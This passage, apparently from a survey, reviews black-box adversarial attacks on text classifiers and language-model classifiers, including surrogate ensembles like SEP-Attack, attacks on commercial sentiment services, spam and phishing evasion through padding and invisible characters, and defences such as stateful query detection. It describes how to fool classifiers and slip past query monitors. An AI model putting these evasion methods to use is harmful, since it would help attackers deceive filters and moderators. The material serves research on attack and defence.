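A mismatch between surrogate and target may also matter less for other kinds of input. In *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers*, Li (2026) attacked language models that classify network connections from lists of measurements. Surrogates based on decision trees, a neural network and a linear model produced similar success rates, although none resembled the targets. The attacks changed numbers such as packet counts, so they avoided the differences in tokenisation that make word changes transfer poorly.

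### Inferring the architecture from the answers

An attacker might use queries to find out the target's architecture before training a copy. In *Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks*, Oh et al. (2017) showed that a classifier's answers can reveal a good deal about how its developers built it. They trained 10,000 small networks to recognise handwritten digits, varying properties such as the number of layers, the training algorithm and the share of the data used. The training took 40 days on one graphics processor.

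They then trained a "metamodel", a classifier whose input is another classifier's answers. It learned from 5,000 of the networks, each of which had processed the same 100 images, and predicted 12 properties of networks it had not encountered before. Its average accuracy depended heavily on what the target returned:

| Images sent | What the target returns | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (guessing) | – | 34.9% |
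| 100 ordinary images | Label only | 39.5% |
| 100 ordinary images | All ten digits in order of likelihood | 69.7% |
| 100 ordinary images | Scores | 73.4% |
| One specially designed image per property | Label only | 52.7% |
| 100 specially designed images | Scores | 80.1% |

Labels alone revealed little, because accurate networks give nearly all ordinary images the same labels. To get around this, Oh and colleagues adjusted an image until networks with a component called max-pooling labelled it "1" and networks without it labelled it "0". With that single query, they could tell whether a network used max-pooling with 94.8% accuracy.

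They also found that adversarial images transferred better within a family of architectures than between families, and used the target's inferred family to make attacks more effective. *DREAM* (2024) also infers such properties of image models, but without needing to know what kind of data the target was trained on.

It is unclear whether this would work as well for text. An attacker can't adjust a sentence as finely as an image, and training thousands of BERT-sized models would take far more computation than training small digit classifiers. But many text classifiers start from one of a few public models, so the attacker may have fewer possibilities to tell apart. Papernot and colleagues suggested the simpler solution of training several substitutes and keeping whichever works best against the target.

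### Combining several surrogates

An ensemble of surrogates lets the attacker avoid choosing a single architecture. If a text fools four different models, it probably exploits a weakness that many models share, so it may also fool a fifth.

*SEP-Attack*, published in April 2026, describes an attack of this kind on text classifiers. To attack BERT, it uses ALBERT, RoBERTa, an LSTM and a convolutional network as surrogates. For each altered text, it measures how far each surrogate's score for the correct category exceeds its highest score for a wrong one, then takes a weighted average of the four differences. It searches for changes to the text that make this average as low as possible.

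The attacker can't tell which surrogate most resembles the target, so the search runs four times, each time weighting the surrogates differently. One run might rely mostly on RoBERTa and another on the LSTM. The method generates many random weightings and picks four that differ strongly from each other.

In each run, the attack first changes about 20% of the words, which is over its limit of 15%, and then restores the original words that matter least until it is within the limit. It does this ten times. Label-only attacks restore words in a similar way, but this attack does all its testing on the surrogates.

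The four runs produce 40 candidates, but the attacker sends only ten to the target. To choose them, the attack replaces a few of the changed words in each candidate with close synonyms and checks how well these variants fool the ensemble. A candidate is more likely to fool the target if its variants also work, because one that works only with its exact wording may depend on a quirk of the surrogates.

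All this takes a lot of computation. For the invented 20-word review, with nine synonyms for each important word, one round would test about 20 deletions, 36 synonyms and a few restorations, or roughly 60 texts. Forty rounds on four surrogates would take almost 10,000 model runs to choose ten texts for the target.

The next table compares the success rates against BERT with those of the best attack that queried the target directly. HAWR applies replacement rules like those Yuan and colleagues developed, and "Ensemble" runs TextFooler on a group of surrogates.

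| Dataset | Best query attack, 100 queries | Ensemble, 10 queries | HAWR, 10 queries | SEP-Attack, 10 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 63.1% | 19.1% | 38.0% | 70.2% |
| AG News | 40.5% | 12.7% | 22.4% | 58.8% |
| Yelp | 45.9% | 27.5% | 42.7% | 93.0% |
| IMDB | 45.4% | 37.4% | 25.9% | 99.1% |

SEP-Attack did best on every dataset, though it had only a tenth of the queries that the direct attacks had. It also led in tests on two commercial services. Long reviews were the easiest targets, probably because the 15% limit allows about 32 changes in an average IMDB review but only three in an MR sentence. Some changes may alter the meaning. In one IMDB example, the attack replaced "good" with "adequate" in praise of the actors' performances. The study does not report testing whether readers would still give the altered texts their original labels.

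These success rates also aren't transfer rates in the usual sense, because the attacker gets ten attempts. If each text had an independent chance t of fooling the target, the chance that at least one of ten would work is:

1 − (1 − t)^10

If the ten versions of a news item succeeded or failed independently, a single-text success rate t of only 8.5% would be enough to produce the 58.8% on AG News. The versions tend to succeed or fail together, so the real rate for a single text is probably higher.

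The results depend on how similar the surrogates' training data was to the target's. The study doesn't report whether the models were trained on separate texts, but it evaluates all five on the same four datasets, which suggests that they shared training data. On MR, BERT classified 96.7% of the sentences correctly and the convolutional network 94.6%, while Jin and colleagues measured 86.0% and 78.0% for similar models. Scores that high could mean that some of the test sentences were also in the training data. An attacker who has to collect their own texts might do considerably worse.

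It is also unclear which parts of the method matter. Choosing the weights at random rather than for variety lowered the success rate on AG News from 58.8% to 57.3%, a difference of about seven of the 465 texts that BERT had classified correctly. Skipping the test of neighbouring texts lowered it to 58.4%. That test covers only one neighbour for texts as short as most AG News items, so it can't add much information.

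On Yelp, the success rate is 89.7% with random weights and 92.7% without the neighbour test. The study compares these with 99.1% for the full method, which would make the same changes matter more here, but it gives the full method's rate as 93.0% in its main results and in two other tables. The 99.1% matches the main result for IMDB and may be a copying error. If 93.0% is correct, random weights lower the success rate by 3.3 points and leaving out the neighbour test lowers it by 0.3. Most of the advantage over the other ensemble attacks then probably comes from repeatedly replacing and restoring words, which the study didn't test separately.

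The advantage shrank when the target was trained less like an ordinary classifier. Against a version of BERT trained on adversarial examples from HotFlip, SEP-Attack succeeded on 33.3% of AG News items instead of 58.8%. BBA, which searches on the target itself, succeeded on 30.0% with 100 queries. Searching on the surrogates was therefore only slightly more effective, though it still needed far fewer queries.

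## Do the laboratory results hold for deployed services and large language models?

In most of the experiments so far, a program counted an attack as successful if the label changed and the altered text stayed within the attack's own limits. If those limits allow edits that change what a reader takes the text to mean, the program also counts as successes some label changes that aren't mistakes by the classifier.

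### What happens under stricter limits

In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020), Morris, Lifland and colleagues asked people whether the changes made by TextFooler and by the genetic search of Alzantot and colleagues preserved the meaning of the texts. On a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"), TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and those from the genetic search 2.70, both below the 4 ("agree") that Morris and colleagues considered the minimum.

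In one film review, TextFooler changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier's label changed from positive to negative, and many readers would probably also judge the new wording negative.

According to a grammar checker, 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of those from the genetic search had more errors than the originals. Some of the errors were ones people rarely make, such as "we can appreciative it anyway". When Morris and colleagues mixed TextFooler's sentences with unaltered ones, people told them apart correctly 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

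Morris and colleagues then kept TextFooler's search and tightened its limits. TextFooler accepts a replacement if the embeddings of the two words have a cosine similarity of at least 0.5, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The new version, TFAdjusted, requires at least 0.9 for words and 0.98 for whole sentences, and rejects changes that add a grammatical error. They tested both versions against BERT.

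| Dataset | Success rate, TextFooler | Success rate, TFAdjusted | Meaning score, TextFooler | Meaning score, TFAdjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| Yelp | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| IMDB | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 | 4.06 |

The limit on word similarity made the most difference. Without it, the success rate on Yelp rose from 5.3% to 74.6%. Removing the stricter limit on sentence similarity instead raised it to 22.9%, and removing the grammar check raised it to 5.8%. Most of TextFooler's success on these reviews therefore depended on replacing words with only loosely related ones.

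The low rates may underestimate how many texts have adversarial examples, because a limit of 0.9 probably excludes some good synonyms as well as bad ones. TFAdjusted also found some clear classifier mistakes. For example, BERT correctly classified a review beginning "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack" as negative, but classified it as positive when "film" became "films".

### Why loose limits make trial and error look easier

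A looser limit gives the attacker more texts to try. In the invented 20-word review, ten words with nine synonyms each gave ten billion possible texts. If a stricter limit left only two synonyms for each word, the number would fall to 59,049.

The extra replacements are also the ones most likely to work. A good classifier's score should change little for a true synonym and much more for a word that changes the meaning. An attack chooses the replacements that lower the score most, so it will tend to pick the worst synonyms on its list. In the invented review, the search replaced "slow" with "unhurried" and "flat" with "subdued". Both new words are less critical, so part of the fall in the "negative" score would have been justified.

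Suppose an attack allows 500 single-word changes, and ten of them flip the label. An attacker who tries them in random order needs about 46 queries on average to find one. If a stricter limit leaves 200 changes and only two of them flip the label, the average rises to 67. If the limit removes all ten because they change the text's meaning, the attack fails however many queries the attacker makes.

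Morris and colleagues measured this effect by running two searches under each set of limits, against BERT on MR.

| Search | Loose limits: success rate | Loose limits: queries | Strict limits: success rate | Strict limits: queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy (TextFooler) | 91.1% | 77 | 10.6% | 27 |
| Genetic | 95.0% | 3,226 | 12.0% | 4,432 |

The greedy search used fewer queries under the strict limits because it had fewer replacements to test. If the averages include failed attempts, however, it used about 85 queries per success under the loose limits and about 256 under the strict ones.

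Under the strict limits, the genetic search used over 160 times as many queries as the greedy search and succeeded only slightly more often. With those limits, the lack of permitted changes mattered much more than the quality of the search. TextFooler had a higher published success rate than the genetic search because it accepted looser synonyms. Under equal limits, the genetic search did slightly better.

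### Do readers still give the same label?

An adversarial example only has to keep its correct label, which is easier than keeping its exact meaning. For example, an edit can slightly change the complaint in a negative review, and the correct label is still "negative".

In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) tested both how people labelled the text and how natural it seemed to them. They showed 378 people short reviews altered by nine attacks on DistilBERT. Most papers that introduced attacks had used fewer than ten human judges, and some had used none. The table shows the results for seven of the nine attacks. FGA is a faster version of the genetic search by Alzantot and colleagues. BAE and CLARE, like BERT-Attack, get replacements from a language model.

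| Source of the text | People gave the correct label | People thought a computer had altered it |
|---|---|---|
| Original reviews | 88.8% | 21.4% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% |
| FGA | 84.2% | 46.5% |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% |
| Particle swarm | 63.5% | 68.5% |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% |

TextFooler does much better here than in the study by Morris and colleagues. People correctly labelled the reviews it altered almost as often as the originals, even though the exact meaning had often changed. With BAE and CLARE, people did little better than chance, so many of those attacks' successes were probably not mistakes by the classifier.

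The source of the replacement words may explain much of the difference. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021) points out that a word can fit the context without preserving the meaning, which is why BERT-Attack filters out antonyms when it attacks sentiment classifiers.

*Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang, 2022) found that four common word replacement methods produce many invalid substitutes. Methods that use the dictionary WordNet, for example, ignore which sense of a word the text uses, so they might replace "flat" in the invented review with "horizontal".

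People were more suspicious of texts whose meaning was unclear. They thought a computer had altered 86.8% of the adversarial texts they found least clear and 25.5% of those they found clearest. Changing more words made people more suspicious but had no measurable effect on whether they gave the correct label.

The study covered only sentiment in texts of up to 50 words. Dyrmishi and colleagues also sampled texts evenly by the share of words changed, up to 40%, so heavily altered texts may be more common in their sample than in an ordinary attack.

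Long texts can keep their label more often than short ones if the attack changes few words. When Guo and colleagues tested LBA, the label-only attack for small query budgets, their ten volunteers gave the original label to 90.6% of the altered IMDB reviews, compared with 70.4% of the altered MR sentences. LBA changed about 4% of the words in the IMDB reviews. The older genetic search for label-only attacks changed about 20%, and only 64.4% of its reviews kept their label.

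These figures allow a rough correction of the success rates:

valid success rate ≈ success rate × share of altered texts that keep their label

This correction lowers LBA's figures from 93.6% to about 66% on MR and from 88.8% to about 80% on IMDB. The corrected figures are probably somewhat too low, because people sometimes disagree with the labels of unaltered reviews too.

An altered text can also keep its label but stop making sense. Guo and colleagues had GPT-4o check AG News items that LBA had altered using 100 queries each. It gave the correct topic for 87.4% of them, almost as many as for the originals (89.4%), but reported fully understanding only 15.5%. They don't report how many of the originals it fully understood, so it is unclear how much of the problem the attack caused.

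Strict numerical limits don't always keep nonsensical words out of the altered text. In *OASIS*, Chen and colleagues required a sentence similarity of at least 0.9 and allowed changes to at most 10% of the words. One accepted text still contained the phrase "coldly are now two signs", where "coldly" had apparently replaced "there". In a sentence of more than 20 words, one nonsensical word may barely affect the similarity score.

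### Attacks on commercial sentiment services

Researchers were attacking deployed systems by 2019, when Jinfeng Li and colleagues introduced TextBugger, an attack that combines misspellings with word replacements. Dyrmishi and colleagues note that TextBugger's targets included Google's Perspective, which rates how toxic a comment is. Those results apply only to the models of the time, and operators can replace a model without telling anyone.

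*SEP-Attack* reports a newer test of sentiment services from Alibaba Cloud and Google Cloud on 100 Yelp reviews. The attack prepares texts using a group of surrogate models and sends ten of those texts to the target. The table also shows the same attacks' results against a laboratory version of BERT on Yelp.

| Attack | Queries allowed | BERT | Alibaba | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | 100 | 45.9% | 56.5% | 17.5% |
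| BBA | 100 | 44.0% | 58.7% | 30.9% |
| LeapAttack | 100 | 31.7% | 59.8% | 29.9% |
| HQA-Attack | 100 | 34.4% | 55.4% | 37.1% |
| TextFooler on surrogates | 10 | 27.5% | 18.6% | 16.5% |
| HAWR | 10 | 42.7% | 9.8% | 18.6% |
| SEP-Attack | 10 | 93.0% | 64.1% | 75.3% |

The four attacks that search on the target itself did better against Alibaba than against BERT. LeapAttack and HQA-Attack did about as well against Google as in the laboratory, while BBA and TextBugger did worse. TextBugger's rate was low possibly because Google's service handles misspellings better. For this task, the commercial models were not consistently harder to fool than a classifier researchers trained themselves.

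All three attacks that rely on surrogates did worse on the services than on BERT, perhaps because the surrogates were trained on different data from Alibaba's and Google's models. An attack that searches on the target adapts to the model it is attacking.

The sample is small. Judging by the percentages, Alibaba's service had classified 92 of the reviews correctly and Google's 97, so SEP-Attack succeeded on about 59 reviews against Alibaba and 73 against Google. Chance alone could shift these success rates by about 10 percentage points in either direction. SEP-Attack's lead over LeapAttack on Alibaba was four reviews, too few to show which attack is better. On Google, its lead over HQA-Attack was about 37 reviews, far more than chance would explain.

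*SEP-Attack* reports no check of the altered texts by human readers, either in these tests or in its laboratory tests. Its limit allows up to 22 changed words in an average Yelp review, which is enough to change the tone.

The result is also weak evidence about spam filters or moderation systems, because anyone who pays can query a sentiment service, and its operator has little reason to expect people to disguise complaints as praise. The task may matter too, since Q-FAKER, the surrogate attack that rewrites half of each text, did far worse against spam filters than against detectors of sensitive information.

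### Large language models used as classifiers

*SEP-Attack* also tested three language models instructed to classify texts. The attack again prepared its texts on surrogate models. The table gives each model's accuracy before the attack, the attack's success rate, and the accuracy after it, which is calculated from the other two figures.

| Model | AG News: accuracy before | Success rate | Accuracy after | Yelp: accuracy before | Success rate | Accuracy after |
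|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 93.0% | 58.8% | 38.3% | 97.1% | 93.0% | 6.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 81.6% | 38.7% | 50.0% | 94.2% | 65.0% | 33.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 75.0% | 41.6% | 43.8% | 93.6% | 72.9% | 25.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 82.4% | 32.3% | 55.8% | 95.0% | 64.4% | 33.8% |

The language models were less accurate than BERT before the attack, especially on AG News, but more accurate after it. BERT had learned from labelled examples of these datasets, while the language models had only an instruction. The language models may therefore have relied less than BERT on accidental cues in the training texts, which the surrogates could also have learned.

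Still, texts altered to fool much smaller models also fooled all three language models on at least about two thirds of the Yelp reviews. This could mean that very different models share weaknesses, or just that the changes really made many of the reviews more positive or negative.

Guo and colleagues also ran LBA on language models, with 50 queries for each MR sentence and 200 for each Yelp review.

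| Model | MR: success rate | MR: words changed | Yelp: success rate | Yelp: words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 90.7% | 14.0% | 97.1% | 8.2% |
| Llama 2 (7B) | 89.6% | 14.9% | 63.1% | 12.9% |
| Vicuna (7B) | 96.6% | 11.4% | 74.7% | 9.8% |
| GPT-4o | 71.7% | 19.8% | 50.7% | 22.3% |

On short sentences, the two smaller language models were about as easy to fool as BERT. On long reviews, all the language models were harder to fool. GPT-4o did best on both datasets, and LBA had to change about a fifth of the words to fool it. The volunteers disagreed with the labels of many MR sentences even when LBA changed only about 12% of the words, so a good part of the 71.7% may come from sentences whose meaning had changed.

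It is also unclear which model the GPT-4o row describes, because the version name that Guo and colleagues give belongs to a small text-to-speech variant.

Under the tighter limits of *OASIS*, but with 1,000 queries, the sequence of three label-only attacks fooled Qwen2.5 on 40% to 60% of texts when the model had only an instruction, and on 41% to 64% after fine-tuning. The same sequence fooled DistilBERT, a small relative of BERT, on 37% to 75% of texts, so Qwen2.5 was not clearly harder to fool.

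The best single attack depended on how the operator had set up the model. When Qwen2.5 was given only an instruction, LimeAttack was the most effective, fooling it on 38% to 54% of texts, compared with 16% to 19% for HQA-Attack. After fine-tuning, LimeAttack's success rate fell to between 16% and 23%, and HQA-Attack's rose to between 38% and 61%. An outsider who knows that a service uses Qwen2.5 would still have to find out by trial which attack works.

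All of these models are small or old by the standards of late 2026. Lan and colleagues' tests of the decision model Jev give some indication of how newer models perform. Almost half of the apparent successes failed a check that the original answer still applied, but the attacks caused mistakes on more than a third of the texts even after these were excluded.

*Whitewashing Hate, Smearing Harmless Content* (2026) tested newer general-purpose models as hate-speech moderators, including GPT-5.1, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 2.5. The attacker gives the model a plausible argument for the wrong label, written as if by a human annotator. In some cases, the model then reinterpreted the post as evidence for that label. An ordinary BERT classifier doesn't have this weakness, because it only assigns labels and can't discuss them. The attack doesn't change the words in the post, so the results don't show how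 well these models resist synonyms and misspellings.

### Do spammers search this way?

Apruzzese and colleagues argued in 2022 that real attackers rarely compute gradients. That would be unsurprising for spam, since a spammer doesn't have the filter's weights. But most black-box attacks in the literature also demand a lot from the attacker, who has to send hundreds of versions of one message and record the classifier's answer to each.

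Hotoğlu, Sen and Can (2025), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters*, argue that querying a filter once for every word of every message is impractical because real attackers have limited access and want to avoid attention. They therefore tested a method that needs fewer queries, using filters they had trained themselves. They sent each word to an LSTM filter on its own, recorded its spam score, and used the resulting list for all messages. As in the good word study of 2005, an attacker can query a word once and use the result many times.

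They then altered the highest-scoring words in spam and the lowest-scoring words in legitimate mail. The table shows the accuracy of three filters on emails from the Enron collection. The list came from the LSTM each time. The dense network is a simple neural network without the LSTM's running summary.

| Change to the selected words | LSTM | Dense network | CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.6% | 98.4% | 98.9% |
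| Replace with synonyms | 96.3% | 96.8% | 97.1% |
| Delete | 65.4% | 79.6% | 77.6% |
| Insert random letters | 64.4% | 79.4% | 77.1% |

Replacing words with synonyms had little effect. Many of the selected words had no synonyms, and the attack, unlike TextFooler, didn't test which synonym would do the most damage. Deleting or misspelling the words worked much better and mostly caused the filters to let spam through. The word list also worked on the dense network and the CNN, which hadn't been used to make it.

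Deleting the words that make a message look like spam may also delete the sender's offer. The method also requires a spam score for each word, but a sender can usually find out, at most, whether a message arrived.

*Million Email Phishing Campaign Uses Text Salting* (Underhill, 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda found more than a million phishing emails that used a simpler trick called text salting, which pads a message with innocuous text to mislead AI-based filters. The good word attacks on the filters of 2005 used much the same idea.

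Kochavi and Wolstencroft (2026), in *ASCII smuggling crosses over from AI prompt injection to phishing evasion*, describe how senders put invisible characters inside words so that email filters don't recognise the words. People had previously used the same characters to hide instructions to AI models. The News International's *Microsoft finds phishers using AI prompt-injection trick* (2026) reports that Microsoft's detections rose from about 21,000 messages on 8 February to more than 1.3 million the next day. These figures count only the messages Microsoft detected, so they don't show how many reached a reader.

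Padding and invisible characters don't fit the usual laboratory rules. Padding can add far more text than a 10% limit allows, and invisible characters change how a program splits up a word but not how the word looks to a reader. A phishing email has to convey its request, and the rest of the text matters only if it makes the recipient suspicious. Morris and colleagues make a similar point about illegally shared documents, whose readers may know that someone has altered the file and not mind.

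The laboratory limits therefore often allow changes in meaning that a spammer could not accept and forbid changes in form that a spammer would make. They also make the attacker work on each text separately, whereas a spammer can use the same padding or invisible characters in a whole campaign. A few test emails could then replace the hundreds of queries that TextFooler needs for a single long review.

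## How can a defender use the attacker's need to probe?

An attacker who searches by trial and error has to compare the classifier's answers to many queries. The operator receives every query and decides what each answer contains, so they can notice the search or make it harder.

### Returning less information

After copying BERT classifiers using their answers, He and colleagues tested two ways of making those answers less useful. The service could return only labels or add random noise to its scores. Each cell gives the transfer rate of adversarial examples made on the copy, with the service's accuracy in brackets.

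| Answers returned | Trustpilot | Yelp | AG News | Blog posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact scores | 48.6% (85.5%) | 35.5% (95.6%) | 47.5% (94.5%) | 64.9% (97.1%) |
| Labels only | 40.2% (85.5%) | 21.6% (95.6%) | 33.0% (94.5%) | 51.4% (97.1%) |
| Scores with moderate noise | 49.7% (85.4%) | 25.4% (95.5%) | 35.4% (94.3%) | 52.2% (95.4%) |
| Scores with heavy noise | 28.3% (63.2%) | 16.6% (87.8%) | 20.0% (76.4%) | 32.8% (62.2%) |

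Returning only labels worked better than moderate noise on all four datasets and left the service's accuracy unchanged. Heavy noise reduced transfer further, but it made the service mislabel almost a quarter of the news items.

The noise reduced the service's accuracy more than the copy's. On AG News, the copy trained on heavily noisy scores was 89.0% accurate, almost 13 percentage points better than the service it imitated. This is probably because the noise cancels out over 112,000 training examples, while a customer gets a single noisy answer.

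A service that returns only labels also forces attackers who search on the target itself to use label-only methods, which were less successful with 100 queries on all but the shortest texts. But it also withholds scores from customers who need them, for example to pass uncertain cases to a human moderator.

### Detecting a search from its queries

An attacker searching for one adversarial example usually sends many versions of the same text. Each version may look harmless, but a long series of near-copies is unusual. A defender can store past queries and look for such a series, a method called stateful detection.

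Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, built a detector of this kind for image classifiers. It works as follows:

1. The service saves each user's recent queries. A neural network E turns each image into a list of 256 numbers, with similar lists for images that look alike.
2. For each new query x, the service finds the 50 most similar earlier queries and computes their average distance from it:

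   d(x) = (1/50) × Σ ‖E(x) − E(x_j)‖

3. If this distance is below a threshold, the service raises an alarm. Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that 0.1% of ordinary images would trigger one.
4. The service closes the account and empties its store of queries.

On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of animals and vehicles, one attack needed an average of 14,720 queries per adversarial example and triggered 288 alarms. Another needed 325,200 queries and triggered 6,377 alarms. Both attacks triggered one alarm for every 51 queries, which is this detector's maximum rate because it needs 50 stored queries before it can check the next one.

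The attacker would have to open a new account after each alarm. Chen and colleagues also estimated that if the service kept each user's last 10,000 queries, an attacker who stayed undetected would pay about $1,500 per adversarial image at Google's prices at the time, compared with $20 without the defence. Storing the queries would cost the service less than a tenth of a cent per user per month.

Closing accounts doesn't stop an attacker who has many of them. Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, found that this detector flagged fewer than 2% of an attack's queries. Attackers who carried on after each alarm succeeded 78% to 100% of the time. Blacklight, their own detector, compares each query with those from all accounts and rejects the suspicious ones. To do this quickly, it reduces every image to a short fingerprint:

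1. It rounds the pixel values coarsely, so that very small changes disappear.
2. It puts the pixels in a row and converts every run of 20 or 50 neighbouring values into a code. The conversion is practically impossible to reverse and depends on a secret random value called a salt.
3. It keeps 50 of the codes as the image's fingerprint.
4. It flags a new image that shares more than 25 codes with any earlier one.

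Li and colleagues tested Blacklight with five attacks on four image datasets. It detected four of the attacks after an average of two to seven queries and the fifth after 19 to 48. When it rejected the queries it had flagged, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. Fewer than 0.1% of ordinary images caused false alarms.

Attackers can adapt to such detectors. *Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that an adaptive attack succeeded 77.6% of the time against Blacklight, compared with 4.1% against the paper's own detector. That detector links each new image to the most similar earlier ones and examines the shape of the resulting network. An attack typically produces a cluster of variants around one image, then moves to a new centre. Unrelated images don't form this pattern.

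### False alarms on innocent queries

A detector that treats more queries as similar catches more attacks but also flags more innocent users. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, proved a limit for a simplified detector. It sorts queries into bins and flags a query if an earlier one is in the same bin. If a is the false-alarm rate and q is the chance that the attacker's change moves a query into another bin, then:

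detection rate ≤ 1 − q × (1 − a)

With q = 0.3 and no false alarms, the detector can catch at most 70% of the attacker's queries. Accepting false alarms on 10% of innocent queries raises the limit only to 73%. Wider bins would reduce q, but more innocent queries would then share a bin.

In a more general version of the proof, the limit also depends on how much innocent queries differ from each other. Some differ very little, such as those from a security camera that may send almost the same picture many times a minute.

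In June 2026, Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, tested this case. They hid 50 attack queries among 5,000 ordinary images and 2,000 camera stills. These are averages over five attacks:

| Detector | CIFAR-10: attack queries caught | CIFAR-10: false alarms | ImageNet: attack queries caught | ImageNet: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
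| Blacklight, default settings | 97% | 31% | 91% | 42% |
| Blacklight, adjusted settings | 67% | 0% | 54% | 0% |
| New method | 100% | 0% | 100% | 6% |

The stills made up 29% of the innocent images and caused most of Blacklight's false alarms. Adjusting its settings removed the false alarms, but Blacklight then missed a third to almost half of the attack queries.

The new method collects at least 15 similar queries, then examines the classifier's scores for them in order of arrival. An attacker bases each query on earlier answers, so the scores tend to drift in one direction, while scores for camera stills vary without a trend. A standard statistical test distinguishes the two patterns. The operator can run this test even if the service returns only labels, because the model still computes the scores.

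### Would stateful detection work for text?

Almost all of this evidence concerns images. Blacklight's fingerprinting method originated in text, where programmers had used similar fingerprints to find copied source code and spam, but Li and colleagues left text classifiers to future work.

The basic idea should carry over. If a detector made a code from every run of three words in the invented 20-word review, it would have 18 codes. Replacing "dull" would change three codes and leave 15 the same, so the versions that TextFooler sends would clearly match each other. The "negative" score also fell in that example, from 0.93 to 0.74, 0.58 and 0.46.

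False alarms could be a bigger problem for text, though. Spam filters receive thousands of near-identical newsletters and form letters, and people copy comments or edit a review and resubmit it. Someone who softens a complaint before posting it might produce the same drift in scores as an attacker. The low false-alarm rates on ordinary images are therefore a poor guide to what a text service should expect.

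Attacks on text also use far fewer queries than attacks on images. The method from June 2026 needed an average of 20 queries to identify an attack on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet. Some label-only text attacks are designed to use at most 50 queries, and SEP-Attack sends only ten texts. When Li and colleagues limited image attacks to ten queries, Blacklight still detected 31% to 100% of them, depending on the attack.

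Few studies have tested such defenses directly on text classifiers. In *BufferSearch*, Lv, Wang and colleagues (2023) write that text attacks make so many queries that monitoring systems can easily catch them, and give this as a reason for designing an attack that makes fewer.

The closest recent work is *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026), which looks for repeated rewording across prompts sent to a language model. The attackers it studies want the model to reveal hidden instructions rather than produce a wrong label. *MalProtect* (2023) applies stateful detection to malware classifiers and, like Blacklight, keeps one query history for all users.

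Detectors of this kind cannot detect a search that runs entirely on a surrogate. Chen and colleagues suggest combining their detector with training on adversarial examples from other models. In their tests on images, this training reduced the success rate of one transfer attack from 74% to 14% and of another from 59% to 16%. It also raised the error rate on unaltered images from 7.8% to 14.6%, about the same as the attacks' remaining success rates.

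### Making the model's answers vary

Search methods such as TextFooler compare scores from different queries, which makes sense only if the same model produced them all. Le, Park and Lee (2020), in *SHIELD*, designed a defence that breaks this assumption. It replaces a classifier's last layer with five small networks, called heads, and combines their scores differently from query to query:

ŷ = (1/5) × Σ α_j w_j ỹ_j, with α = softmax((w + g)/τ)

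Here ỹ_j stands for the scores from head j, and w_j measures how well that head suits the text. The random noise g changes the weight each head gets, and a low τ gives almost all the weight to one head. Training also encourages the heads to rely on different features of the text.

If deleting "dull" lowers the "negative" score, the attacker can't tell how much of the fall comes from the missing word and how much from the change of heads. In one example from the study, misspelling "dirty" does the most damage against an ordinary model, but the shifting scores lead the attacker to misspell "people" instead.

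Le and colleagues tested SHIELD with 14 attacks. This table shows BERT's accuracy under five of them, without and with the defence:

| Attack | Film reviews | Hate speech | Clickbait |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 8% → 26% | 25% → 42% | 44% → 92% |
| DeepWordBug | 27% → 42% | 27% → 55% | 58% → 95% |
| PWWS | 14% → 35% | 32% → 43% | 64% → 94% |
| BERT-Attack | 4% → 17% | 36% → 48% | 25% → 86% |
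| Particle swarm | 14% → 12% | 38% → 40% | 75% → 87% |

SHIELD added about 8% more weights to BERT and hardly changed its performance on unaltered texts. It helped much more with clickbait than with film reviews, where most attacks still succeeded. It helped least against particle swarm, perhaps because a population search depends less on any single comparison. The results for TextFooler and DeepWordBug may overstate how well SHIELD works, because Le and colleagues used these two attacks to choose τ.

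Hoang, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations*, get a similar effect without retraining. Their defence, AdvFooler, adds a little random noise to the numbers that pass between the model's layers. They prove that, when the noise is small, a word's measured importance varies randomly around its true value.

Suppose two words have true importance scores of 0.23 and 0.15, and the noise typically shifts each score by 0.1. The attacker would then rank them in the wrong order about 29% of the time. AdvFooler came close to the best existing defences on two datasets, with little loss of accuracy. Because the noise is meant to be too small to change the label, it should be less effective against attacks that use only labels.

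*SEP-Attack* includes a separate test of SHIELD, with different datasets and small query budgets. These are the attacks' success rates against ordinary BERT and against BERT with SHIELD:

| Attack | Queries allowed | AG News | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 100 | 18.8% → 19.8% | 7.1% → 4.1% |
| BBA | 100 | 40.5% → 39.2% | 45.4% → 37.8% |
| LeapAttack | 100 | 30.4% → 28.2% | 26.1% → 19.0% |
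| HQA-Attack | 100 | 33.0% → 41.6% | 27.8% → 24.4% |
| SEP-Attack | 10 | 58.8% → 47.1% | 99.1% → 97.9% |

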